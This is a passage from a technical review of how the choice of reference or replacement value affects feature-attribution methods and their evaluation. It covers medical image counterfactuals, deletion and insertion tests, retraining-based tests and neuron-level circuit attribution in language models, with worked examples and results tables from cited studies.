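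They exaggerated the shortcut on purpose, but it also exists in ordinary data. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) tested how robust pneumothorax models were to such shortcuts. Models trained only on yes-or-no labels scored 0.46 on the same measure, compared with 0.82 for models trained on outlines of the disease. Geiger and colleagues trained their X-ray classifier on yes-or-no labels, with images from a public pneumothorax competition that Kina and Petersen also used, but do not report whether it relies on drains.

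If a model for detecting pneumothorax relies on the chest drain, an accurate map would highlight the drain and lose points for attribution outside the outline of the disease. A reference that keeps the drain would produce a better score but a misleading explanation. For example, suppose the model is $f = 0.8d + 0.2p$, where $d$ is 1 if the X-ray shows a drain and $p$ is 1 if it shows a pneumothorax. For a patient with both, a reference with neither gives the drain 0.8 and the disease 0.2. A reference that removes only the disease gives the drain 0 and the disease 0.2, so all the attribution goes to the disease even though the model depends mostly on the drain.

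The model's output at the reference can reveal this problem. In the example, it is still 0.8 after the disease has gone, far from the neutral output that Geiger and colleagues require. Their diffusion model doesn't use the classifier, so the output at each of its counterfactuals needs checking. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images according to written instructions, reports a similar check after removing medical devices, rather than disease, from X-rays. A classifier still detected devices, probably because devices and disease often occurred together in its training data.

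Geiger and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which measure how the model's output changes rather than how well a map matches the outline. As a control, they took the map from the black reference and removed everything outside the outline. This should have improved the result if the tests favored medically relevant pixels, but it did not do so consistently, and they set the tests aside. They acknowledge that the replaced pixels may have distorted the scans, or that the classifier may use information outside the outline. The second possibility would also undermine the scores they kept.

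### Generators that change too much or too little

If a generator alters healthy tissue, the classifier can respond to differences unrelated to the disease. Geiger and colleagues found that the average pixel inside the outline of the diseased area changed 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as the average pixel outside it, and conclude that the generators left the surrounding anatomy largely intact. But the diseased areas are small, and when they used the size of each pixel's change as an attribution map, 87% to 97% of the total fell outside the outline.

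Some methods present this difference directly as the explanation, including the one in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), which covers tuberculosis and brain tumors. Integrated Gradients also uses the classifier's gradients, which reduced the share outside the outline from about 90% to about 60% on the MRI scans. The raw difference matched the counterfactual references only in PR-AUC on manometry.

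A counterfactual image can also differ too little from the original scan. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that methods that follow the classifier's gradient tend to find changes that people can't see but that greatly alter the prediction. The disease would still be visible in such a reference, and by completeness the attributions would divide the whole change in output among meaningless differences. Searching through an autoencoder's codes reduces this risk because the decoder can't produce arbitrary patterns of pixels.

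The X-ray counterfactuals may still have changed too little. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure the distance between groups of images. This distance was 21 between two sets of healthy X-rays and 414 between healthy and diseased ones. The autoencoder's counterfactuals were 388 from the healthy X-rays and the diffusion model's were 348, so they closed only 7% and 17% of the gap. On the MRI scans, the autoencoder closed 78%. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that realistic counterfactuals were hardest to generate for X-rays, which may explain the small improvement on those images.

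### Testing a map with its own image pair

Paired images can also test an attribution map without a doctor's outline. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) uses electron microscope images of fruit-fly synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. A network can classify synapses by the chemical messenger they release, but human experts can't, so nobody could have drawn the right outlines.

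Eckstein and colleagues train a cycle-GAN, a network that translates images from one class to another and back. They translate each image into the other class and keep the pair if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 80%. The translated image serves as the reference. To test the resulting map, they copy the highest-ranked areas of the real image into the translated one. If the map is good, a small patch is enough to turn the prediction back to the original class. Their score is the area under the curve of this change against patch size, so higher is better.

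They also created images that each contain two of three shapes, and trained a classifier to identify the missing shape. The missing shape defines the class, just as a missing feature defines some swallowing disorders.

| Map | Handwritten digits | Synapses | Missing shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, translated reference | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
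| DeepLIFT, black reference | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT, translated reference | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Difference between the two images | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Integrated Gradients with a black reference did no better than a random map at finding a missing shape. The plain difference between the images did as well as any version of Integrated Gradients on the digits and shapes, but not on the synapses, where the translation probably also changed features that the classifier didn't use.

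The reference also changed which method appeared best. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity for the input and the reference, ranked fourth of five on the synapses with the methods' usual settings and first with translated references.

This test measures what changes the model's output, so a map that correctly highlights a shortcut can score well. But the test favors translated references, because the same image pair supplies both the reference and the pixels to copy. Copying pixels that are identical in both images has no effect, and a map based on the translated reference automatically gives those pixels zero attribution. A map based on a black reference may give them some of its highest ranks.

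Eckstein and colleagues discarded failed translations, which left some inputs without an explanation, and they warn that the successful translations may not represent the whole dataset. Their method also needs a separate cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, or 45 for ten classes. The same group, the Funke Lab, developed the approach further in *QuAC* (2024), which reports previously unknown visual differences between synapses.

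### The closest image of a chosen class

Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020), in *GANMEX*, generate a reference to explain why a model chose one class rather than another. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "why an apple and not an orange" should highlight color. The ideal reference $x'$ for an input $x$ and a target class $t$ minimizes

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert - \log R(x') - \log S_t(x'),$$

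where $R(x')$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_t(x')$ is the classifier's probability for the target class. The three terms keep the reference close to the input, realistic and in the target class. A generative network learns to produce such images, with the classifier itself judging whether they belong to the class.

Shih and colleagues tested the method on photographs of objects pasted onto background scenes. If two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the attribution should fall on the part that differs. They scored the method by dividing the average attribution in the shared area by the average in the area that differed, so a lower score is better.

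| Reference | Object differs | Scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest real image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random real images of the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| Generated image | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The generated images worked best as references, though the shared object still received slightly more attribution when only the scene differed. The nearest real image worked worse than random images, and worse than a black image when the object differed. Even the nearest photograph in a training set can be very different from the input, so close matches may be harder to find for images than for houses or loan applicants.

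An experiment by Shih and colleagues raises a question about the medical study. They replaced the weights of a digit classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time, to check whether the maps changed. With a black reference, the maps still showed the digit. With GANMEX, both the references and the maps changed. Neither changed much when the generative network was trained with its own judge instead of the classifier. Shih and colleagues conclude that those explanations were not specific to the classifier.

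Geiger and colleagues consider it an advantage that their diffusion model ignores the classifier, because this rules out circular reasoning. The two positions reflect different aims. A reference built without the classifier lets a doctor compare several classifiers on the same medical question, against the same healthy scan. One built with the classifier shows what that classifier labels healthy, even if the label is wrong. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses only the classifier, to help clinicians understand how a model fails. The experiment with random weights favors references built with the classifier, since changing the reference alone can change the map.

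### A group of real scans

Real images can replace generated ones as references if they are good enough. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumor-free slides as references to explain how a model recognizes tumors in microscope slides. It avoids all-zero references because the model works on encoded patches, in which zeros may have an unintended meaning, and average references because they are often biased toward the most common class.

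Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare an image with a whole group of real images, using the feature channels in the last convolutional layer of a network. Each channel produces a coarse map of where it responds. Let $z$ be the average response of each channel to the explained image, $\mu$ the mean of these values across the reference group, and $S$ a matrix that records how much the group varies. The channel weights are

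$$w = S^{-1}(z - \mu),$$

and the explanation is the weighted sum of the channel maps. If the channels vary independently, a channel receives a large weight when the explained image is far from the group's mean and the members of the group are similar to each other. Unlike Integrated Gradients, DiffCAM does not divide a difference in output, so completeness doesn't apply.

On chest X-rays, Li and colleagues measured how well each method found the diseased area. For pneumonia, DiffCAM had a PR-AUC of 0.492, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM, which weights the same kind of channel maps by their gradients, and 0.317 for Integrated Gradients. All three scored much lower for pneumothorax, at 0.093, 0.076 and 0.063 respectively.

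DiffCAM doesn't use the model's prediction, so it also works on networks that produce no diagnosis, but it is less suitable for explaining a diagnosis. If the last layer encodes a patient's age but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it, a map comparing an old patient with a young reference group could still highlight signs of age. The X-ray scores, like those of Geiger and colleagues, measure how well a map finds the disease, whether or not the classifier relied on it. On the X-rays, Li and colleagues compared DiffCAM only with other attribution methods and did not test a generated healthy scan in place of the reference group.

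## How the replacement value changes the ranking of attribution methods

For most photographs, nobody knows which pixels a model relied on, so researchers test attributions by altering the photograph and observing how the output changes. If an attribution method ranks the pixels well, overwriting the top-ranked ones should change the prediction quickly. The researcher has to choose a replacement value for those pixels, and that choice can determine which method appears best.

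### Deletion and insertion step by step

The most common tests are deletion and insertion, which Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Overwrite the top-ranked pixels with their values in a replacement image, such as an all-black one.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its output for the explained class.
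4. Continue down the ranking until only the replacement image remains, then average the recorded outputs.

A lower average is better, because it means that the output fell early. An insertion test starts from the replacement image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two scores as

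$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot (1 - M_k) + r \odot M_k\big), \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot M_k + r \odot (1 - M_k)\big),$$

where $x$ is the explained image, $r$ the replacement image and $N$ the number of pixels. The mask $M_k$ is 1 for the $k$ highest-ranked pixels and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on the sizes of their attributions.

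The table applies the formulas to the two-pixel model $f = 3a + 2b$ at the input (0.6, 0.8).

| Replacement | Pixel overwritten first | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $a$ | 3.4, 1.6, 0 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| Black | $b$ | 3.4, 1.8, 0 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Gray | $a$ | 3.4, 3.1, 2.5 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
| Gray | $b$ | 3.4, 2.8, 2.5 | 2.65 | 3.25 |

Both tests favor putting $a$ first when the replacement is black and $b$ first when it is gray. In each case, attributions against a reference of the same color rank the pixels in the same order.

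### Why the matching reference wins in a linear model

The same thing happens in every linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Overwriting feature $i$ lowers the output by $c_i = w_i(x_i - r_i)$. With $d$ features, the one overwritten at step $j$ stays overwritten until the end, so its effect counts $d - j + 1$ times. If $u_j$ is the feature overwritten at step $j$, then

$$\mathrm{Del} = f(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(d - j + 1)\,c_{u_j}.$$

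This score is lowest when the features are ranked in decreasing order of $c_i$. Both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give feature $i$ the attribution $c_i$ when the reference is $r$. The insertion score is $f(r)$ plus the same sum, so the same order is best there too. For a linear model, the best reference is therefore always the replacement image, so neither test can show that black is a better reference than gray.

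Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, derive results of this kind for specific attribution methods. Their first proposition says that if zero is the replacement value, four methods give the best possible order in a linear model:

- Input×Gradient.
- Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference.
- Occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and measures the fall in output.
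- RISE, which hides random parts of the input and averages the outputs for which a feature stayed visible.

All four methods rank the features by $w_i x_i$, so the proposition is correct. The derivation gives Integrated Gradients only half of $w_i x_i$, which would violate completeness, but halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

Picard and colleagues wrongly conclude in their second proposition that SmoothGrad (without multiplication by the input) and Saliency, which uses the gradient alone, perform best when deleting a feature means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. Both methods rank features by $w_i$, largest first. But the noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. A low deletion score therefore requires deleting the features with the smallest weights first, the reverse of this order.

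The error also occurs in the two-pixel model. Adding noise to $a$ and then $b$ raises the average output from 3.4 to 4.9 and then to 5.9. In the reverse order, the output rises to 4.4 and then to 5.9. Saliency ranks $a$ first because it has the larger weight, and so gets the worse score. Its order would be best if deletion subtracted the same amount from every feature.

The error doesn't affect the paper's experiments, where the uniform-noise scheme overwrites pixels instead of adding to them. In a linear model, this has the same average effect as overwriting with mid-gray, so the best order ranks pixels by $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$. The broader claim that the replacement value determines the best method is therefore still true.

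### Eleven ways to overwrite a pixel

Deep networks aren't linear, so Picard and colleagues also measured the effect in practice. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 classifier and ran deletion tests on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 replacement schemes:

- *Single colors:* zero, the average or median color of the dataset, or a random color.
- *Noise:* values from a uniform or a normal distribution.
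- *Material from the same photograph:* its average color, or its own pixels shuffled locally or across the whole image.
- *Scrambled frequencies:* the photograph treated as a sum of wave patterns, with either the strengths or the phases of the waves shuffled.

The deletion rankings changed substantially from one replacement scheme to another. They were just as unstable when the researchers tested a different type of network, a vision transformer, with nine schemes. The researchers warn that someone could choose a scheme to make a particular method look good.

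Schinagl and colleagues found much steadier rankings for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They tested ten versions of attribution methods on 50,000 photographs with three replacement images. The table shows the deletion scores for six of these versions. AHA is their own method, and TIS, Transition Attention and LeGrad are recent methods for transformers.

| Method | Black | Average color | Blurred photograph |
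|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.1195 | 0.1327 | 0.1621 |
| TIS | 0.1205 | 0.1331 | 0.1725 |
| LeGrad | 0.1390 | 0.1554 | 0.2053 |
| Transition Attention | 0.1402 | 0.1551 | 0.2011 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1555 | 0.1751 | 0.2266 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.2542 | 0.2802 | 0.3230 |

All ten versions ranked in the same order whether the replacement was the average color or the blurred photograph. Using black changed only the order of LeGrad and Transition Attention, whose scores were nearly equal. The insertion rankings also differed by only one swap of adjacent versions.

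The two studies don't necessarily conflict. One tested three fairly smooth replacement images, a much narrower range than the other's 11 schemes, which include noise and scrambled frequencies. Picard and colleagues also present their results mainly as rankings, which can change a lot when scores are close. Their study shows that an unusual scheme can reorder the methods, while the results for ViT-B/16 suggest that switching between the most common replacements may change little.

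Even when the ranking of methods is stable, scores computed with different replacements are not comparable. AHA beats Integrated Gradients with each of the three replacements, but its score with the blurred photograph (0.1621) looks worse than the score for Integrated Gradients with black (0.1555). A reader who took these two numbers from different papers would rank the methods wrongly.

The choice of photographs can also matter. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the test using the protocol of a rival method, MDA. That protocol uses 5,000 photographs that the classifier recognizes with high confidence. Both versions overwrote pixels with black. Among the nine methods tested in both, MDA fell from fourth place to seventh, and Integrated Gradients rose from eighth to fifth.

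### Why insertion rankings are steadier

On ResNet50, Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings changed much less than deletion rankings when the replacement value changed. Insertion rankings were slightly less stable on the transformer. The linear formula does not explain the difference between insertion and deletion, since under it both should depend equally on the replacement value.

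Picard and colleagues attribute the difference to out-of-distribution images. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of replacement values, which is unlike anything in the training data. The methods that do best move the network away from such images in the fewest steps, whichever scheme produced them. To measure how unusual each altered image was, the researchers recorded the distance between its features inside the network and those of the nearest training image.

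They say that 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data. The 80% appears to be a cutoff they chose, not a share they measured. They marked the steps that together supplied 80% of each score and found that the images in those steps were mostly far from the training data during insertion and mostly close to it during deletion. The deletion result makes sense because the output is highest, and adds most to the score, while the photograph is still nearly intact.

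Insertion rankings that stay steady across the 11 schemes are weak evidence that the rankings are correct. Every scheme starts from strange images, so they could produce similar rankings because they share the same flaw.

Stefan Blücher, Johanna Vielhaben and Nils Strodthoff proposed a different remedy in 2024. According to Picard and colleagues, the three researchers found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement, so they combined the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. The combined rankings were more stable in their experiments. When Picard and colleagues tried the measure with 12 methods and 10 replacement schemes, the rankings still varied with the replacement. They think the earlier study missed this because it didn't include schemes that remove a lot of information.

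The two-pixel model supports their reply. With black, the combined score is 1.8 if $a$ comes first and 1.6 if $b$ does. With gray, it is 0.3 if $a$ comes first and 0.6 if $b$ does. Both tests give a better score to the order that matches the replacement, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove that order's advantage.

### Removing information without creating strange images

A good replacement should remove the information in a pixel without making the image too strange for the network to handle sensibly. Picard and colleagues compared the schemes on both requirements, measuring the removal of information by how far the network's raw class scores fell and strangeness by the image's distance to the nearest training image. The schemes that removed more information also produced stranger images, and none did well on both measures.

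Tan's warning that an image can look empty to people but not to a network also applies to images made entirely of replacement values. When Picard and colleagues gave ResNet50 such images, it assigned a high probability to some class under most replacement schemes.

Another option is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. Picard and colleagues object to this with the well-known example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test starts by removing the snow. The generative model then fills the hole with more snow, and the classifier's output hardly changes. When the test later removes the dog, the generative model may fill that hole with snow too, which adds evidence for "husky". The correct map therefore gets a poor score.

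They also give an example in which one map deletes scattered random pixels and another deletes a connected area. A diffusion model rebuilds much the same picture in both cases, so the two maps get the same deletion score. The score may therefore reflect the generative model more than the classifier.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the replacement should depend on the classifier but not on the explained photograph. They generate one image per classifier by solving

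$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $m$ holds the average strength of each wave pattern in the dataset, and $\varphi$ holds the phases, which determine where the patterns line up. $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns these into an image, and $h$ gives the activity that the image produces just before the network's last layer. The optimizer adjusts only the phases to bring this activity as close to zero as possible. If the activity is zero, the class scores depend only on the constants in the last layer. The images differed widely among nine classifiers, so an image with no information for one classifier may contain some for another.

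This image balanced the two requirements better than the existing schemes did. Part of the improvement follows from its design, because the researchers measured information removal by the drop in class scores, and setting the network's internal activity to zero also lowers those scores. They did not show that using the image makes the ranking of attribution methods more accurate. A patch of it pasted into a photograph may affect the classifier differently from the whole image, because the edge of the patch can look like a feature. If the deletion test overwrites pixels with this image instead of black, an attribution method that uses the image as its reference may gain the same advantage that methods with a black reference have when the test uses black.

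### Telling the time from a photograph of a plant

Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, changed the reference but kept the deletion test fixed. They trained networks to estimate the time of day from a photograph of a plant. They treated time as an angle on a 24-hour clock, so that 23:50 and 00:10 are 20 minutes apart. Everything in the photographs except the plant was already masked to black.

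In the deletion test, the researchers set the highest-ranked 10% of pixels to black, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step, they measured how far the predicted time moved, and they averaged the nine results. A larger change is better, unlike in the usual deletion score. The table shows the averages for a ResNet18 network on 767 photographs. All the methods are versions adapted to angles, and the Integrated Gradients version explains the predicted angle directly.

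| Method | Average change in predicted time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 7.79 |
| Occlusion | 6.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, blurred reference | 6.16 |
| LayerCAM | 5.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, other photographs as references | 4.36 |
| LIME | 2.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, gray reference | 0.91 |

Integrated Gradients is the best method in this table with a black reference and the worst with a gray one. By comparison, when Bin Zaqy and Bent used a blurred reference and switched between explaining the angle and explaining the network's raw outputs, the score changed by at most 0.033 hours on any of four networks. A study that used only one reference could have ranked Integrated Gradients first or last, depending on which reference it used.

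The black background explains most of the difference. About 90% of the pixels are black, and a black reference gives them an attribution of exactly zero. The plant's pixels therefore rank first, and nearly the whole plant disappears when the test overwrites the first 10%. After that, the image is almost entirely black, so the predicted time hardly changes in the remaining steps. The high score shows that the method ranks the plant above the background, but it is weak evidence of how well the method ranks the parts of the plant.

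With a gray reference, every black background pixel differs from the reference by half the brightness range, so the background can receive attribution. But when the test replaces pixels with black, these background pixels don't change. Many of the replacements therefore can't affect the prediction, and the score drops sharply.

The other two references fall in between. A blurred photograph is still black far from the plant, so most of the background receives no attribution. Other photographs contain plants in different positions, so a background pixel can receive attribution wherever one of them shows part of a plant. This explains why other photographs did worse than blur here, but it doesn't show that they are worse references in general.

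Bin Zaqy and Bent also measured *directional consistency*, which tests whether the attributions have the right sign. They deleted each of the 100 pixels with the highest positive attributions in turn and counted how often the predicted time fell, as it should when a pixel that raised it is removed. It fell 59.4% of the time with the black reference, 60.1% with gray, 59.9% with blur and 65.3% with other photographs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

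This measure is steadier because it uses only 100 of about 50,000 pixels. Overwriting a background pixel would count as a failure because it can't change the prediction. The 60.1% for gray therefore means that most of the 100 pixels were part of the plant, even though the longer ranking contained a lot of background.

For this reason, Bin Zaqy and Bent prefer directional consistency for testing signed attributions. But a measure can also be steady because it hardly distinguishes good attributions from poor ones. On two of the other three networks, the score with a blurred reference was only 52% to 53%, too close to chance to show that the signs were informative. The comparison of references also covers only one trained copy of one network.

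### Choosing a reference to suit the test

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing pixels with either the average color or a blurred copy of the photograph. Similarly, the blurred reference matched the two strongest references, training images and uniform noise, when the test also used blur. The researchers left to future work whether noise references would improve if the test replaced pixels with noise, and whether training-image references would improve if it used other photographs.

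They also tried deleting a box around the center of each attribution map, because a single deleted pixel's neighbors contain much of the same information. All the references then did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. This is probably because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph, where the center of a random map also tends to lie.

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) exploits the match between reference and test. It learns which type of reference tends to score well on a chosen measure for a given kind of photograph. It then draws eight references, computes an attribution map from each and keeps the map with the best score. The references are alternative values for the activity inside the network, not for the pixels. The table shows how often each type of reference produced the best map on ResNet101, another classifier. The last measure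 is how often the classifier becomes more confident when the map is used to hide the background.

| Reference | Deletion | Insertion | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise centered on the explained image | 19% | 41% | 56% |
| Uniform noise | 51% | 26% | 33% |
| Blur | 24% | 9% | 8% |
| Constant value | 4% | 13% | 2% |
| Training images | 2% | 11% | 1% |

Uniform noise works best for deletion, and noise centered on the explained image works best for the other two measures. Every column uses the same classifier and photographs, so these differences come from the measures. Barkan and colleagues report that the trends in their results held when they changed the color used to hide pixels, which suggests that the matching effect isn't the only cause.

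Barkan and colleagues' method beat all its competitors on all eight measures, but the comparison gave it an advantage. It kept whichever of eight maps scored best on the test, while each competitor produced only one. If the scores of eight equally good maps were drawn independently from a bell curve, the best would be about 1.4 standard deviations better than the average. Barkan and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving single types of reference the same number of draws. Their method then quickly approached the score of the best type for each measure, which shows that it learns which references suit a test. A user who changes the measure may therefore get a different explanation for the same prediction.

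Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps that optimize the deletion and insertion scores. They acknowledge that these scores depend on the replacement image and are only proxies for explanation quality. To check that the maps still reflected the classifier, they retrained the classifier on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The mapping network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. After a few rounds of adjustment against the retrained classifier, it highlighted the circle. Optimizing for a test can therefore produce useful maps, but a high score on that test is not independent evidence of their quality. For this reason, they also report other measures, on which their method remained competitive.

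### Retraining the model on altered images

If the problem is that the network has never seen images with missing pixels, one solution is to train a network on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures how much its accuracy falls. Because the replacement value appears in the training images, the new model can learn to ignore it.

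Retraining takes a lot of computation, since comparing eight attribution methods at five levels of deletion would require 40 new models, before any repetition. It also tests a different model from the one the attributions explain. Sturmfels and colleagues give an example with two features that carry nearly the same information, of which the original model uses only the first. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to that feature. After the researcher deletes it and retrains, the new model learns to use the second feature instead, accuracy barely falls, and the accurate attribution looks wrong. A deletion test without retraining would avoid this mistake, because the original model can't switch to the second feature.

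The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the image's class. If a map outlines a bird and the researcher deletes the bird, the retrained model may learn to recognize the bird-shaped hole. Yao Rong and colleagues found that ROAR ranked methods inconsistently depending on whether the most or the least important pixels were deleted first, and they attributed this to the class information in the shape of the deleted area. Their alternative, ROAD, requires no retraining and fills the deleted pixels with noisy estimates calculated from the surrounding ones, so that the hole is harder to detect.

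Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, tested whether such rankings stay the same across a wider range of networks and datasets. They compared eight attribution methods on 13 combinations of network and dataset, deleting pixels in both orders. The datasets included satellite images, food, and indoor and outdoor scenes. The rankings often differed between networks, between datasets and between the two deletion orders. Across this wider range, ROAD was no more consistent than simpler replacements.

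The rankings did stay consistent when Duan and colleagues compared copies of the same network saved at different points in its training. Noise would have changed these rankings too, so the disagreements are unlikely to be just noise. To deal with the disagreements, they count how often each method beats each other method across all the settings and combine the results into one ranking. This reduces the influence of any single setting, but a method that ranks first overall may still do badly on the network a user wants to explain.

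### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of references should change only the reference and keep the model, photographs, explained class and attribution formula the same. It should also account for computation, because averaging over many references takes more samples than using one. Researchers can give each method the same number of samples to compare them at equal computation, or run each until its attributions stop changing to compare the references themselves.

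The replacement value should vary. A researcher comparing black, gray, noise and real photographs as references can also use each as the replacement, which gives 16 combinations. If every reference scores best only when the replacement matches it, the scores reflect the match rather than the quality of the reference. There is stronger evidence for a reference that also scores best with the other replacements. The plant study varied only the reference, and Schinagl and colleagues varied only the replacement, so neither study can separate the quality of a reference from its match with the replacement.

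Some combinations are less informative than others. Overwriting with black couldn't change the black background in the plant photographs, so a researcher should first check how many pixels each replacement changes. Reporting the scores for each replacement separately is also useful, because an average over black, gray and blur can hide the fact that a method does well on only one of them.

When real photographs supply the replacement values, the researcher must also choose which photograph replaces which. In the two-pixel model, suppose the available replacements are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). With the first, overwriting $a$ lowers the output by 1.5 and overwriting $b$ raises it by 0.2, so a ranking that puts $a$ first scores better on the test. With the second, overwriting $a$ raises the output by 0.9 and overwriting $b$ lowers it by 1.4, so a ranking that puts $b$ first scores better. Averaging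 over both replacements gives the same result as using gray, and the ranking with $b$ first again scores better.

A benchmark should therefore test every attribution method on the same pairs of explained and replacement photographs, with several replacements for each explained photograph. The replacements should differ from the photographs used as references. Otherwise, reference and replacement match again, as they did when Eckstein and colleagues used one image pair for both the attribution and the test. A random photograph may also contain the explained class, and replacing one husky with another leaves the evidence in place, much as inpainting does. Excluding that class avoids this problem, but the test then measures what distinguishes a husky from other things rather than the effect of missing information.

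## Paired prompts and zero values as references inside language models

An attribution method can score the internal steps of a language model instead of the words in its prompt. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then move information between tokens, and MLPs, which are blocks of thousands of neurons, process the information at each token. The values these components produce are called *activations*. Researchers use attribution to find a *circuit*, a small set of components that accounts for one behavior, such as choosing the right verb form.

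Each activation needs a reference value, just as a pixel does. The usual choices are zero, the activation's average over many prompts, and its value on a *paired prompt*, which differs from the original in one respect, such as having a singular subject instead of a plural one.

### A plural subject and its singular pair

After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The paired prompt is "The parent", which takes "is". Researchers usually explain the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".

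Suppose this difference depends on two neurons. The number neuron $n$ is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. The verb neuron $v$ is 2 when a verb should come next and 0 otherwise. The model computes $m = nv$, because the subject's number matters only if a verb should come next. So $m$ is 2 for "The parents" and −2 for "The parent". The table shows the Integrated Gradients attributions for "The parents", assuming that singular and plural subjects are equally common and that a verb is due at one in ten positions in ordinary text.

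| Reference | $n$ | $v$ | Output at reference | Attribution of $n$ | Attribution of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompt | −1 | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean over agreement prompts | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both sentences need a verb, so the verb neuron has the same value in each and gets no credit when the paired prompt is the reference. It gets half the credit when the reference is zero. Without this neuron, the model would not favor "are", but the neuron doesn't explain why the model outputs "are" rather than "is".

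A mean activation can behave like either a paired prompt or a zero value when used as the reference, depending on which prompts are averaged. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its mean over a set of reference prompts and its deviation from that mean. Replacing the activation with the mean removes only the deviation, while replacing it with zero removes both parts.

### Circuits of about 200 neurons

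*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both paired prompts and zero values as references to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts followed four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" needs a singular verb, although the nearest noun is plural. Each pattern had 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

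Their version of Integrated Gradients scores a neuron with activation $v(x)$ on the original prompt $x$ as

$$a_v = \big(v(x) - v_0\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v = v_0 + \alpha(v(x) - v_0)} d\alpha.$$

$v_0$ is the neuron's activation on the paired prompt in the paired setting and zero in the unpaired setting. The circuit consists of the neurons with the highest average scores. As written, the formula changes one neuron at a time, so completeness can fail. In the two-neuron model, each neuron receives a score of 2 when the reference is zero, so the scores total 4, although the output differs by only 2.

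Arora and colleagues also used RelP, a faster method that multiplies $v(x) - v_0$ by a single gradient. It computes this gradient through a simplified copy of the model and halves it wherever the copy multiplies two quantities that depend on the input. They prove that the scores then add up to the output if the reference is zero. With the paired prompt as the reference in the two-neuron model, RelP gives the number neuron a score of 2 and the verb neuron a score of 0. These scores add up to 2, but the output differs by 4 between the two prompts.

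To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its mean activation and ran the model. They then did the reverse, replacing the circuit's own neurons and keeping the rest, $\bar C$. The two scores are

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Circuit completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

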